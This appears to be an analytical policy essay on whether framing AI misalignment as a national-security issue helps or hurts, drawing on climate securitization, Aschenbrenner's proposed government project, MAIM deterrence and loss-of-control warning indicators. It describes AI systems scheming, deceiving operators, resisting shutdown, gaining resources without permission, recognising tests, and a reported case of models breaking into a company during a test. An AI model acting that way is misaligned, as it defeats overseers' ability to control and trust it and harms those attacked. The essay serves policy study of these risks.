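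In some cases, security language also accompanied real limits on emissions. Oels reports that warnings of a threat to survival helped bring about an ambitious German target in 1990 of cutting carbon dioxide by 25%. Trombetta credits climate security with helping the European Union agree on a common energy policy, including a plan to get 20% of its energy from renewable sources. She would count a securitization as successful whenever it produces policies that governments probably would not have adopted otherwise. Britain, which promoted climate security abroad more than almost any other country, passed a law in 2008 with a target of cutting emissions by 80% by 2050.

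Leaving the security agenda can also hurt an issue. Bill Clinton's administration created a Pentagon office for environmental security in 1993. In 2005 George W. Bush's administration removed the phrase "environmental security" from the National Security Strategy. It also cut the programme's funding where it could and exempted many military activities from environmental law. The subject did not return to normal politics and flourish there, though Wæver might have hoped it would.

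There is fairly good evidence that security officials listened, but it is harder to show that they changed emissions policy. Europe's renewable energy plan was also a response to worries about fuel supply, and Britain passed its law after finding in 2006 that it would miss its earlier target. Both governments might have acted without the security argument, though it gave them another reason to.

### What survived 2025

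In March 2025 the American intelligence agencies left climate change out of their annual threat assessment for the first time in more than a decade (Axios, *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list*, 2025). The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told senators that awareness of the environment "is a given" and that the assessment dealt with the most critical threats (Musto, The Independent). The agencies omitted climate change again in 2026 (Sikorsky, *US Intelligence Community’s 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, 2026).

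The Pentagon went further. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department "does not do climate change crap". To save $30 million, the department cancelled 91 studies on climate and social science, including some on whether warming could make Africa less stable. On 17 March Hegseth banned spending on climate planning and told leaders to delete references to climate change from mission statements. Floodlight's *Pentagon retreats from climate fight even as heat and storms slam troops* adds that the armed services' climate plans disappeared from public websites. For 2024, the department had requested $5 billion for climate spending, but its 2026 budget request proposed cutting $1.6 billion of such spending.

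Hegseth's memo made exceptions for assessing weather risks, carrying out environmental reviews and strengthening bases. Even a sceptical secretary has a reason to keep this work, because storm damage is expensive. Repairing and improving one Florida air base after a 2018 hurricane cost nearly $5 billion. The work that survived was therefore what most directly served the military's own needs, and it had the least to do with the causes of warming.

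Two decades of warnings from generals and admirals did not protect the rest of the military's climate work from Donald Trump, who had called climate change a hoax and later used the same word about an AI takeover. Bret Strogen, an Army energy adviser in Trump's first term, thinks the Biden administration may have turned programmes that had never aimed to cut emissions into targets by adding climate planning to them. Some defenders of the work now appeal to rivalry with China. Sherri Goodman, who founded CNA's board of retired officers, called ignoring the science "a gift to China".

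### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like climate change, misalignment is an unintended harm, and governments may be tempted to deal with its effects instead of its source. But the two problems differ in several ways that limit what we can learn about one from the other.

Nearly everyone adds to global warming, so a climate agreement has to bind most of the world's large economies. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. Those two governments could restrain most of that development if they wanted to, so the weakness of climate treaties is a poor guide to what an AI agreement could achieve. Their control will shrink if many more groups learn to build such systems cheaply.

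AI also changes much faster than the climate, over months rather than decades. Because climate change was slow, politicians could postpone decisions from the Bali climate conference to the one in Copenhagen, and then turn to the financial crisis. Armies also had time to adapt, but people who had lost control of a capable AI system might not.

The Copenhagen School held that a persuasive security claim offers a way out of the threat. It was clear from the start that the way out of climate change was to burn less coal, oil and gas, but governments lacked the will to pay for it. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very capable AI system does what people intend. Slowing development would give researchers time to find out but would not itself solve the problem. Security budgets can pay for research, so they might achieve more for AI than they did for the climate. But a minister could also fund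 some research without slowing development.

The largest difference between climate change and AI is that AI is itself a strategic asset. States want cheap fuel, but their militaries don't want the warming it causes. The AI system that might escape control may be the same one that finds weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. A defence ministry worried about the climate builds a sea wall, which does the climate little harm, but one worried about AI may build more powerful AI. The atomic bomb is the better precedent here, and the climate case probably makes security framing look safer for AI than it is.

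Limits on AI would also hurt different people than limits on emissions do. Emission limits impose costs on households and poor countries now, largely for the benefit of people elsewhere or not yet born. At the Security Council in 2007, Ghana's delegate asked how Africa could fight climate change without giving up the 8% growth it needed to reduce poverty. Limits on AI would first hurt developers and their investors, and later anyone who would have gained from faster progress, but they would protect these people too. This gives political leaders a better reason to act than they had on climate, although a few rich companies with much to lose can lobby very effectively.

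The most transferable lesson is that an agency tends to work on the part of a problem that suits its tools. For AI, the equivalent of building a sea wall is protecting power grids and government networks against attacks by AI systems. This protection is worth having and would limit the damage from some misaligned systems, but it does not change how developers train them, just as a sea wall does not reduce emissions. A government could therefore spend heavily on this kind of AI security without reducing misalignment.

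The events of 2025 also suggest that commitments last longer in law than in policy documents. American climate security work rested largely on strategies, budget requests and threat assessments, so a new administration could reverse much of it within weeks. Britain put its emissions target in an Act of Parliament, and ministers cannot change it without Parliament's approval. A legal duty on developers to test for misalignment would be harder to secure than a paragraph in a threat assessment, but it would probably last longer.

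## How could security framing help work on misalignment?

Supporters of security framing think it can persuade politicians to back a legal duty to test for misalignment. They also argue that governments have money, spies and legal powers that no AI company has, that security agencies are used to preparing for rare disasters, and that what one country does to protect itself often protects others. Each claim has some merit, but most of the resulting measures would limit the damage from a misaligned system or give researchers more time. Only a few would make AI systems more likely to do what people intend.

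### Money, intelligence and legal force

Very few people work on misalignment. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, counts about 1,100 AI safety researchers worldwide. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who now heads Microsoft's AI business, called for hundreds of thousands, in an effort like the Apollo programme. AI companies could afford to hire more, but each has a commercial reason to spend the money on more capable models instead.

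A government can raise enormous sums in an emergency once it believes there is one. Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the example of Covid-19 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Within weeks of the mayor of New York encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than a tenth of the country's annual output.

Governments also have powers that money can't buy. Their intelligence services can watch a foreign AI project and warn a company about spies on its staff. A developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, but a government can order every developer in the country to wait.

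A larger budget doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a way to align very capable systems. New researchers need years of training, and an agency may prefer to fund work it already understands, as defence ministries did with sea walls. Money would still buy computing power and test facilities fairly quickly. The power to make developers wait is probably the more dependable advantage, because it works even while alignment remains unsolved.

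### A lead to spend on alignment

Aschenbrenner combines these advantages in a proposal for a government project. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, to be so powerful militarily that a lead of a few months could decide a war. He argues that once officials understand this, they will not leave its development to start-ups, just as they would not have left the atomic bomb to one. He predicts some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. The AI companies might become defence contractors, as Boeing is, or merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the state.

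Aschenbrenner (2024) thinks a government AI project must begin by protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. He complained that the leading companies treated security as an afterthought, and he doubts that any private company could keep out Chinese intelligence if it made stealing the weights its main aim. The government could vet and monitor researchers, move them into secure buildings and guard the data centres.

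This matters for alignment because he wants the United States to be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety. If it were a year ahead of China, it could spend three months investigating a model that had given worrying test results and still be nine months ahead. If Chinese spies had stolen the weights, there would be no lead to spend, and everyone's safety would depend on how careful China was. Competing American companies could not easily agree to spend the lead, whereas a single project could decide to.

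He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and make a decade's progress in about a year. Officials would then have to decide from ambiguous measurements whether to delay the next training run, perhaps while receiving intelligence that China was racing ahead. He compares this to fighting a war and wants a clear chain of command. He suggests offering other countries a deal modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in which they would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety commitments.

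However, a government with a lead may not want to use it to pause for safety research. The American bomb project continued after the fear of a German bomb had gone. The head of an AI project created to beat China would have to justify every pause to people who had funded it to move fast. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises Aschenbrenner's essay for favouring national security so heavily over the safety of humanity. The lead may also be too short for much research. By 2025, some analysts thought China was only months behind.

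Aschenbrenner partly concedes the point about government. He isn't confident that a government project would handle safety competently, and he recounts how badly the atomic bomb project started. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and for most of 1941 an American committee ignored a British finding that a bomb was possible. But he argues that relying on start-ups would be worse. That is fair with respect to competition between American companies, which a single project would end. But a single project would not remove the pressure from China, which might well increase its own efforts in response.

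### Rivals who stop each other

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that China would wait for such a project to succeed. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's project if it seemed about to give that rival complete dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had named China as the threat. Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

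They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a dangerous project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. The methods range from spying to cyberattacks on data centres and, according to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, even military strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. The threat is believable because large data centres are hard to hide or put underground.

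*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) names "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement, as something states would try to deter. Recursion could give one state an overwhelming advantage. It could also produce a misaligned system that no state controls, because people would barely supervise the design of each new generation. A Chinese official who cares only about American power would therefore have reason to stop it, as would one who fears an escaped AI system. This is the most promising part of the theory, because rivalry would make both governments cautious even if neither had been persuaded to put humanity ahead of the nation.

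Critics have raised several practical problems, which Hendrycks and Khoja try to answer:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Recursion might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could react (David Abecassis) | Most projections put it at months to years |
| A state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue (Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND) | Defending against sabotage is expensive and slows the project, and the state can choose less risky methods |
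| States can't see each other's progress well and might attack too early (Rehman and colleagues; Jason Ross Arnold) | Any race has this danger; agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it |

The last reply is only half convincing. Poor information is dangerous in any race, but a doctrine that makes sabotage normal may also make governments quicker to use it. Inspections would reduce the danger, but they require the kind of cooperation the theory was supposed to do without at first. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to give states a reason to accept inspections, and they hope it will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years.

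Deterrence also covers only some of the ways in which people might lose control of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues write that armies and companies could come to depend on automation until nobody had meaningful control, that someone could deliberately release a powerful system, or that automated research could advance faster than its safeguards. Sabotage addresses the third of these, but overreliance on AI in a rival's ministries is unlikely to lead a government to attack a data centre.

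MAIM also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants to protect American data centres against sabotage, while Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid defences so strong that rivals would see them as an escalation. A government could guard its model weights against theft while leaving its data centres open to sabotage, but the access a rival needs for spying and sabotage would also make theft easier. Officials who accept that superintelligence is a security problem would still have to choose between these plans.

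### Preparing for a disaster that has not happened

Security agencies spend much of their time on events that may never occur. Elected politicians have less reason to do this, because voters rarely reward them for preventing something nobody saw. Several groups have recently tried to apply the agencies' methods to loss of control over AI.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a method from intelligence work called indications and warning. An agency that fears an invasion lists in advance what an enemy would have to do first, such as moving fuel and field hospitals to the border, and then watches for those steps. The three work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and Steven Kelly previously worked at the FBI and on the National Security Council staff. They argue that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make loss of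 control a national security priority.

Their list has seven indicators. An AI system might scheme, manipulate people, deceive its operators, resist shutdown, or obtain money, access or other resources without permission. It might also competently pursue an aim that fitted its training but causes harm in a new situation, or gradually lose its alignment while in use. They report that researchers or users have already seen all seven. The warning depends on where the behaviour occurs and how often.

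| Level | What observers have found |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Many incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, several indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Broken controls, corrections that do not work and harm on a large scale |

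The scale would let engineers and executives agree on a response before an emergency. That could help, because the institute found in two simulated crises that participants did not understand what a loss of control might lead to.

The levels soon became harder to apply. The scale treats tests and real use as separate, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into a real company, Hugging Face, while taking part in a test. The method also suits a danger that builds up slowly, which is what Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect. If a capable system behaved well until it could no longer be stopped, the warning might not come until level 5. Their list of indicators is most useful for the less extreme failures that would come before such a system, and it gives governments specific things to ask developers about.

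Stix and colleagues' advice on limiting what AI systems can access fits risk management, but they also borrowed from emergency planning. For Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), they reviewed 130 publications, found 12 concrete scenarios and compared them by how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop. They separated minor failures from serious ones using the level of economic damage at which the American government already treats an event as national, so emergency planners can compare a loss of control with other disasters. Stix and colleagues hope that clearer categories will prevent false alarms, which could make officials dismiss the whole subject.

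In March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, helped run a workshop for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five possible situations for 2030, ranging from a halt in AI progress to a "rogue" superintelligence that nobody can control. It recommends that no one develop superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, and that the United States and China prepare to cooperate. The report doesn't necessarily represent the workshop participants' views, but it suggests that national security planning need not lead to a plan to race.

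Security agencies may not be as careful with their own AI systems. Apollo lists the military among the settings where a loss of control would be most serious, and argues that officials should sometimes give up a use of AI because it is too dangerous. But *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the pursuit of military AI is lowering the safety standards that defence systems normally have to meet. Security institutions are good at planning for disasters, but that doesn't ensure that commanders will accept a slower or less capable system to prevent one.

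### Reaching politicians who distrust AI safety

Some politicians see "AI safety" as a campaign by companies for favourable rules, or by activists for more regulation of any kind. They may take the same danger more seriously when someone describes it as a matter of national security. For example, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, a 2024 report commissioned by the American government warned of "urgent and growing risks to national security" that could, at worst, threaten the human species.

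In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy, which oversees American nuclear weapons laboratories, would evaluate the likelihood of "loss-of-control" scenarios. The senators' definition covers systems that disobey instructions, pursue aims their designers did not intend or resist shutdown, so it includes misalignment as well as the inability to stop it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take the bill as a sign that policymakers now see loss of control as a national security concern. The bill is good evidence that two senators from different parties see it that way, but it remains a securitizing move until Congress passes it.

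The attack on Hugging Face also led Leah Siskind, who studies how America's enemies use AI, to call for stronger federal oversight of AI companies. She works at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank known for its hard line on Iran and China. Her article *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), which appeared in The National Interest, objected to companies describing such escapes as things that happen to them. Someone at OpenAI had reduced the models' safety limits for the test, someone had designed the test environment, and someone had given the agents a tool that let them reach the internet.

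Although her research concerns America's enemies, Siskind blamed American developers and did not ask for a faster race. That June, Anthropic had called for a temporary global pause because its models were close to improving themselves without people, the kind of research that Hendrycks and Khoja want states to deter. Siskind was impatient with such warnings from AI companies and asked why they warned of extinction while continuing to accelerate. A security specialist can thus take misalignment seriously without trusting the people who have talked about it most.

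Goldstein, who studies technology and international security at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that any of this will get the US government to act soon. In 2026 he expected political deadlock to last for years, even though company heads and scientists had warned about losing control of AI since 2023. He wants the leading AI companies to agree on common tests and reporting rules, and to pay for an independent research centre. If he is right, the state's greater power would help little, because nobody will decide to use it in time.

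Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI systems hacking important networks on their own, to end this kind of hesitation. One occurred in the summer of 2026, but Trump still called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Security language has reached some people outside the AI safety movement, including a Republican senator and a specialist on foreign threats, but it has not yet persuaded the president, whose agreement matters most for emergency action. Goldstein's alternative also has a weakness, because it relies on companies to restrain themselves while they compete.

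### When one country's protection helps others

National security measures may reduce a danger to everyone, even when a government means only to protect its own citizens. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this "positive linkage", developing an idea from Buzan and Wæver. For example, a government afraid of terrorists might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or make companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. Other countries would then face less risk from engineered diseases too.

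A security measure aimed at a rival can also reduce shared risks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine that the United States orders AI companies to protect their weights so that China can't copy them. The order would also keep the weights from criminals and terrorists, and might slow a worldwide AI race. They include loss of control among the dangers a government could act against for selfish reasons. They add that states can act alone first and later negotiate over problems they can't solve by themselves, as happened before the Biological Weapons Convention.

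Their examples mainly concern theft and misuse, and they carry over to misalignment to very different degrees.

| Measure | Against thieves and malicious users | Against a misaligned AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Prevents copying | May stop the system from copying itself elsewhere, but does not change how it behaves |
| Checking DNA orders | Blocks dangerous orders | Blocks them equally well if the system places them |
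| Training models to refuse dangerous requests | Stops many users | Helps little if the system ignores its training |
| Testing for misalignment before use | Helps little | May reveal the problem, unless the system recognises the test |

Officials already have a strong reason to protect model weights, and some of that protection would also help against misalignment. For example, limits on how much data can leave a data centre would hinder both a spy and an escaping model. But protecting weights does nothing about a misaligned model that its own developer uses every day and allows to write code and run experiments. OpenAI's models attacked another company without anyone stealing their weights first. Checks on DNA orders work better because they apply regardless of who places the order or why.

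A country would do the most to reduce misalignment by testing domestic models and delaying those that failed. This would directly benefit people abroad, since a system that escaped from an American data centre could attack computers anywhere. Sharing alignment research would also help foreign developers make their systems safer. But an American testing law would not cover dangerous models in other countries, and Congress might hesitate to slow American companies if it expected foreign ones to continue. Protecting model weights helps a country keep its lead, so governments are likely to adopt it sooner than testing, even though testing would do more about misalignment.

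## How could security framing push misalignment aside?

A government can guard its lead in AI and still neglect misalignment. Critics of national security framing describe four ways this could happen. Officials may come to see a rival state, rather than the AI system, as the threat. They may treat every delay as a defeat, even when nobody is racing them. They may stop listening to people outside the security establishment, or redefine "safety" to fit rapid military use. American defence policy in 2026 gives fairly strong evidence that officials are hurrying and redefining safety, but less evidence that they have closed the debate.

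### The rival takes the AI system's place

The 2024 essay *Against Aschenbrenner* applies Nathan Sears's theory to *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a government project to build superintelligence before China does. By the essay's count, Aschenbrenner used the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" 6 times. He used "existential" 7 times, but only once clearly about the danger AI poses to humanity, and 3 times about an "existential race" with China. He worried most that China or another adversary would steal the weights of a model able to do AI research on its own.

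An official worried about China will see a more capable American model as protection, even if that model might escape control. *Against Aschenbrenner* therefore predicts that national security framing will rule out a moratorium or a joint international project, and perhaps even companies' existing voluntary safety policies.

Phrase counts are weak evidence that security framing pushes misalignment aside. A writer who wants to persuade security officials will use their vocabulary, and Aschenbrenner still wanted room for about six extra months of alignment research. One reader of the essay noted that he seems to think alignment is solvable in that time. If so, he may simply have judged China the greater danger.

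Government records would be better evidence if they showed that officials moved staff and money from testing American models to assessing Chinese ones after adopting the national framing. President Trump's use of China to dismiss warnings of an AI takeover suggests that this framing can push misalignment aside, although he might have dismissed the warnings anyway.

### Delay as defeat

In a race, asking for three more months of testing seems to give the rival three months. This is true even if the rival isn't racing, because officials act on what they believe. Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, argue that mistaken fears about other countries' technologies have led the United States to rush into military technologies it did not necessarily need. They borrow the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a buildup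 that poorly matches the dangers a state faces. One example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.

Researchers disagree about whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt it. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it were in a race for survival. However, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, mention that the head of Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, though this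 is a company's plan rather than the Chinese government's. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

The clearest official example of this urgency is a memorandum of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Pentagon. In it, the department's head, Pete Hegseth, told senior leaders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. He considered moving too slowly a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and expected them to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release.

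Hegseth may have used "alignment" to mean agreement between offices and policies, since he uses it that way elsewhere in the memorandum. But whatever he meant, thirty days leaves little time to look for misalignment, and he gave no estimate of the risks he was comparing.

Showing that belief in a race was itself causing the hurry would require a case in which officials learned that their rival was far behind and still refused to slow down. The American bomb project after late 1944 is such a case, but nobody has yet documented one for AI.

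### Who can still object

*Against Aschenbrenner* also warns that a secret government project would take decisions away from the people most worried about misalignment. The physicists who wanted international control of the bomb lost influence this way. The essay suggests that the public takes the dangers of advanced AI more seriously than governments do, so shutting the public out of the debate would remove a source of caution.

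Secrecy can narrow a debate, but a debate can also narrow in the open if the people whose job is to object lose the power to stop anything. Hegseth's memorandum created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The "blockers" he wanted to eliminate included obstacles in testing, evaluation and certification. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official account of a speech by Hegseth, that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". A tester who holds back a model because of doubts about it might then have to defend the delay against the charge that it endangers soldiers.

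Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, fear that a race would shut out much more of the country. If superintelligence could overpower foreign armies, the company, project leader or agency that controlled it would have a similar advantage over everyone else at home. A rushed project would also give the public no say in the principles that guide the system's response to illegal orders from its operators.

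Still, this mechanism depends on who is inside the security establishment. Some security specialists have been more cautious about loss of control than the president, and a closed meeting of such people might slow development. American scientists, senators and company heads were also still debating AI in public in 2026. The strongest evidence that the debate had narrowed would be independent testers losing the ability to examine models and publish their results after a security agency took charge of the models.

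### What "safety" comes to mean

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute describe what they call "safety revisionism". They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established engineering terms with vaguer ones, and that this lets armed forces adopt AI systems that would fail older standards.

Under the older approach, a society first decides how much harm it will tolerate from a technology. Engineers turn this into a threshold, such as the highest acceptable probability that a protective system fails when it is needed. The four standard levels for this probability range from 0.001–0.01% at the strictest to 1–10% at the weakest. The developer then has to show in a safety case that the system meets the threshold.

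Khlaaf and West trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. Starr believed that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and the public and its representatives should decide which to accept. He developed his methods during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, which suggests that rivalry does not have to lower safety standards.

According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies have muddled these steps. They object that Google DeepMind uses a safety case to help set a target, when a safety case is meant to prove that a system meets one. Other companies promise to show that their models will not "strategically undermine" safety measures, but do not say how small the chance of failure must be.

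The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In computer security, it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use it to mean probing a model for harmful answers, which shows little about how the model would perform when helping to choose targets in a war. A Pentagon group called Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate such models for defence, adopted the AI companies' approach of testing general capabilities. Its work led to a new unit for rapid experimentation.

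Hegseth openly redefined a related term, "responsible AI." Lopez reports that at the department it now means "objectively truthful" systems that staff use securely and within the law. The definition does not cover whether people can direct or stop the system. Hegseth also told officials to buy models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications, so a developer that thought its model too unreliable for some task could not use its contract to forbid that use.

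However, Khlaaf and West do not want defence officials to pay more attention to misalignment. They regard warnings of a threat to humanity as speculative, and argue that such warnings have helped AI companies take over decisions about acceptable risk. They distinguish alignment research, which is about whether a system has the right aims, from safety engineering, which is about whether it causes harm. They think confusing the two made it easier for Vice President JD Vance to dismiss safety as "hand-wringing" in 2025 and call for reliable power plants instead, even though safety engineering makes power plants reliable.

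Their complaint about vague claims is convincing, but their treatment of misalignment as hypothetical is harder to accept now that OpenAI's models have attacked Hugging Face. The standards they defend would help against misalignment, because a limit on harm applies whatever the cause. A developer could not sell a model for a particular use without showing that it would stay within the limit, whether the model was scheming or just unreliable.

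*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) proposes something similar. Developers would have to give defence and homeland security officials structured evidence that a custom-built model is unlikely to be misaligned, and unlikely to cause harm if it is. This shows that defence testing can include misalignment, but it was only a proposal. Three months later, Hegseth set out to remove barriers to fielding AI and ordered officials to bring all AI guidance into line with his memorandum. If required tests disappear from the new guidance and contracts while the word "responsible" stays, Khlaaf and West's concern will be much better supported.

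### When is a delay worth it?

A short calculation shows how these mechanisms can change a decision. The figures are invented. Suppose that a government could delay a powerful model for six months of safety work. The delay would cut the chance of a misalignment disaster by 2 percentage points, but raise the chance that a rival wins by 10 points. If D is the loss from the disaster and R is the loss from the rival's victory, the delay changes the expected loss by:

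0.10R − 0.02D

The delay reduces the expected loss only if 0.02D is greater than 0.10R, that is, if the disaster is more than 5 times as bad as the rival's victory.

Framing affects how bad each outcome seems. An official who thinks a Chinese victory would end the nation may consider it about as bad as human extinction, and so refuse to delay. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if the United States builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they consider all the bad outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An official whose referent object is humanity would probably consider extinction far more than five times as bad as a foreign victory, since people can recover from foreign rule. When the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test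 would destroy the atmosphere, he similarly thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind.

Framing also affects the estimates:

| What officials believe | Cut in chance of disaster | Rise in chance of rival's victory | How many times worse the disaster must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting figures | 2 points | 10 points | More than 5 |
| The rival is very close behind | 2 points | 20 points | More than 10 |
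| The rival is hardly trying | 2 points | 1 point | More than 0.5 |
| Tests show that the model badly needs more work | 5 points | 10 points | More than 2 |

If an agency spends most of its effort studying a rival, it will have detailed intelligence about the risks of waiting but little more than a guess about the benefits of waiting. It may then underrate those benefits without anyone deciding to ignore misalignment.

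The calculation so far assumes that the rival's system would do what the rival wants. Suppose instead that it has a 10% chance of causing the same disaster. The 10-point increase in the chance of a rival victory then adds 1 point to the chance of disaster, so the delay cuts the total chance of disaster by only 1 point. The delay also adds 9 points to the chance that the rival wins safely, so it is worthwhile only if the disaster is more than 9 times as bad as a safe rival victory. If the rival's system has a 20% chance of causing disaster, the delay does not reduce the total chance at all. This is the best argument for racing that accounts for misalignment, and it resembles Aschenbrenner's.

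But the argument assumes that the rival will be equally careful whatever its competitor does. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to push states to move resources from controlling AI to making it more capable. Suppose that America's delay raises the rival's chance of winning from 40% to 50%, but also eases the pressure on the rival, so that the chance of its system causing disaster if it wins falls from 20% to 15%. The overall chance of a disaster caused by the rival then falls from 8% to 7.5%. Together with the original 2 points, the delay cuts the chance of disaster by 2.5 points. The chance that the rival wins safely rises from 32% to 42.5%, so a disaster has to be only 4.2 times as bad as a safe win by the rival for the delay to break even. A modest effect on the rival's caution therefore strengthens the case for delay.

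Roussel and colleagues used game theory to examine what happens when both states can choose to race or pause. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If both states think losing control would do enough harm compared with the benefit of winning, both pause out of self-interest. If they think it would do little harm, both race. When their estimates of the harm fall in between, they may both be willing to pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the state behind tries to catch up. The temptation to race is strongest when they are nearly level. The model makes pausing look somewhat too good, because a real pause would leave some risk. But it shows why framing matters, since states act on how much harm they think losing control would do.

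### Can a lead be spent on safety?

Aschenbrenner's answer is to get far enough ahead that a delay no longer risks defeat. A large lead would make the 10 points in the calculation much smaller. Katzke and Futerman reply that, on his own assumptions, the lead is unlikely to exist when he needs it. For superintelligence to be as decisive in war as he expects, it would have to improve so fast that others could not catch up, and researchers would then have very little time to find ways of controlling it.

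A rival that saw this coming would also have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but its enormous data centres would be hard to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and the project would have no lead to use.

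Leads in AI may also be short-lived. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Test scores don't cover stronger models that a company may have but has not released. Still, a government that gave up safety rules to gain a lead could lose that lead and be left without the rules.

Even with a real lead, officials would have to be willing to use it for alignment. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that they would first have to set aside the sense of national emergency that got the project funded. Hegseth's memorandum offers some evidence for this, since he wrote that the American military already led its adversaries in adopting AI and must "build on its lead". That lead was in using AI, not building superintelligence, but he treated it as a reason to go faster. Rendall and colleagues similarly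 doubt that the Trump administration cares enough about alignment to use a lead for it.

A government might still pause an AI project. Congress could decide before the project began which test results would trigger a pause and how long it would last. The best evidence for Aschenbrenner's view would be a government that believed it was ahead and still held back a powerful model because of such results.

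Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement with China. They think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. Even imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

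The payoffs are invented, and they assume that winning alone is worth far less than a shared halt. An official who thinks only about the rival may rank winning alone above every other outcome. For that official, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. So how the issue is framed may determine whether an agreement looks sensible. Katzke and Futerman also concede that verification would become harder if developers could train superintelligence on smaller or scattered groups of computers.

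### Was a better route open?

Several readers of *Against Aschenbrenner* accepted much of its criticism but not its conclusion. One agreed that Aschenbrenner had not properly considered treating AI as a threat to humanity, but still thought he was more likely to be right about what to do. Another liked his emphasis on protecting model weights and his argument that governments would manage the danger better than companies.

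The most practical objection was that no better approach was politically feasible. In the summer of 2024, one reader expected Trump to do well and thought that his running mate, Vance, saw AI safety as a left-wing cause. The reader thought national security officials might be the only people worried about AI whom Republicans would listen to, and asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor an appeal on behalf of humanity could succeed. The reader proposed only talking to these officials, but expected that to lead more or less inevitably to a Manhattan Project.

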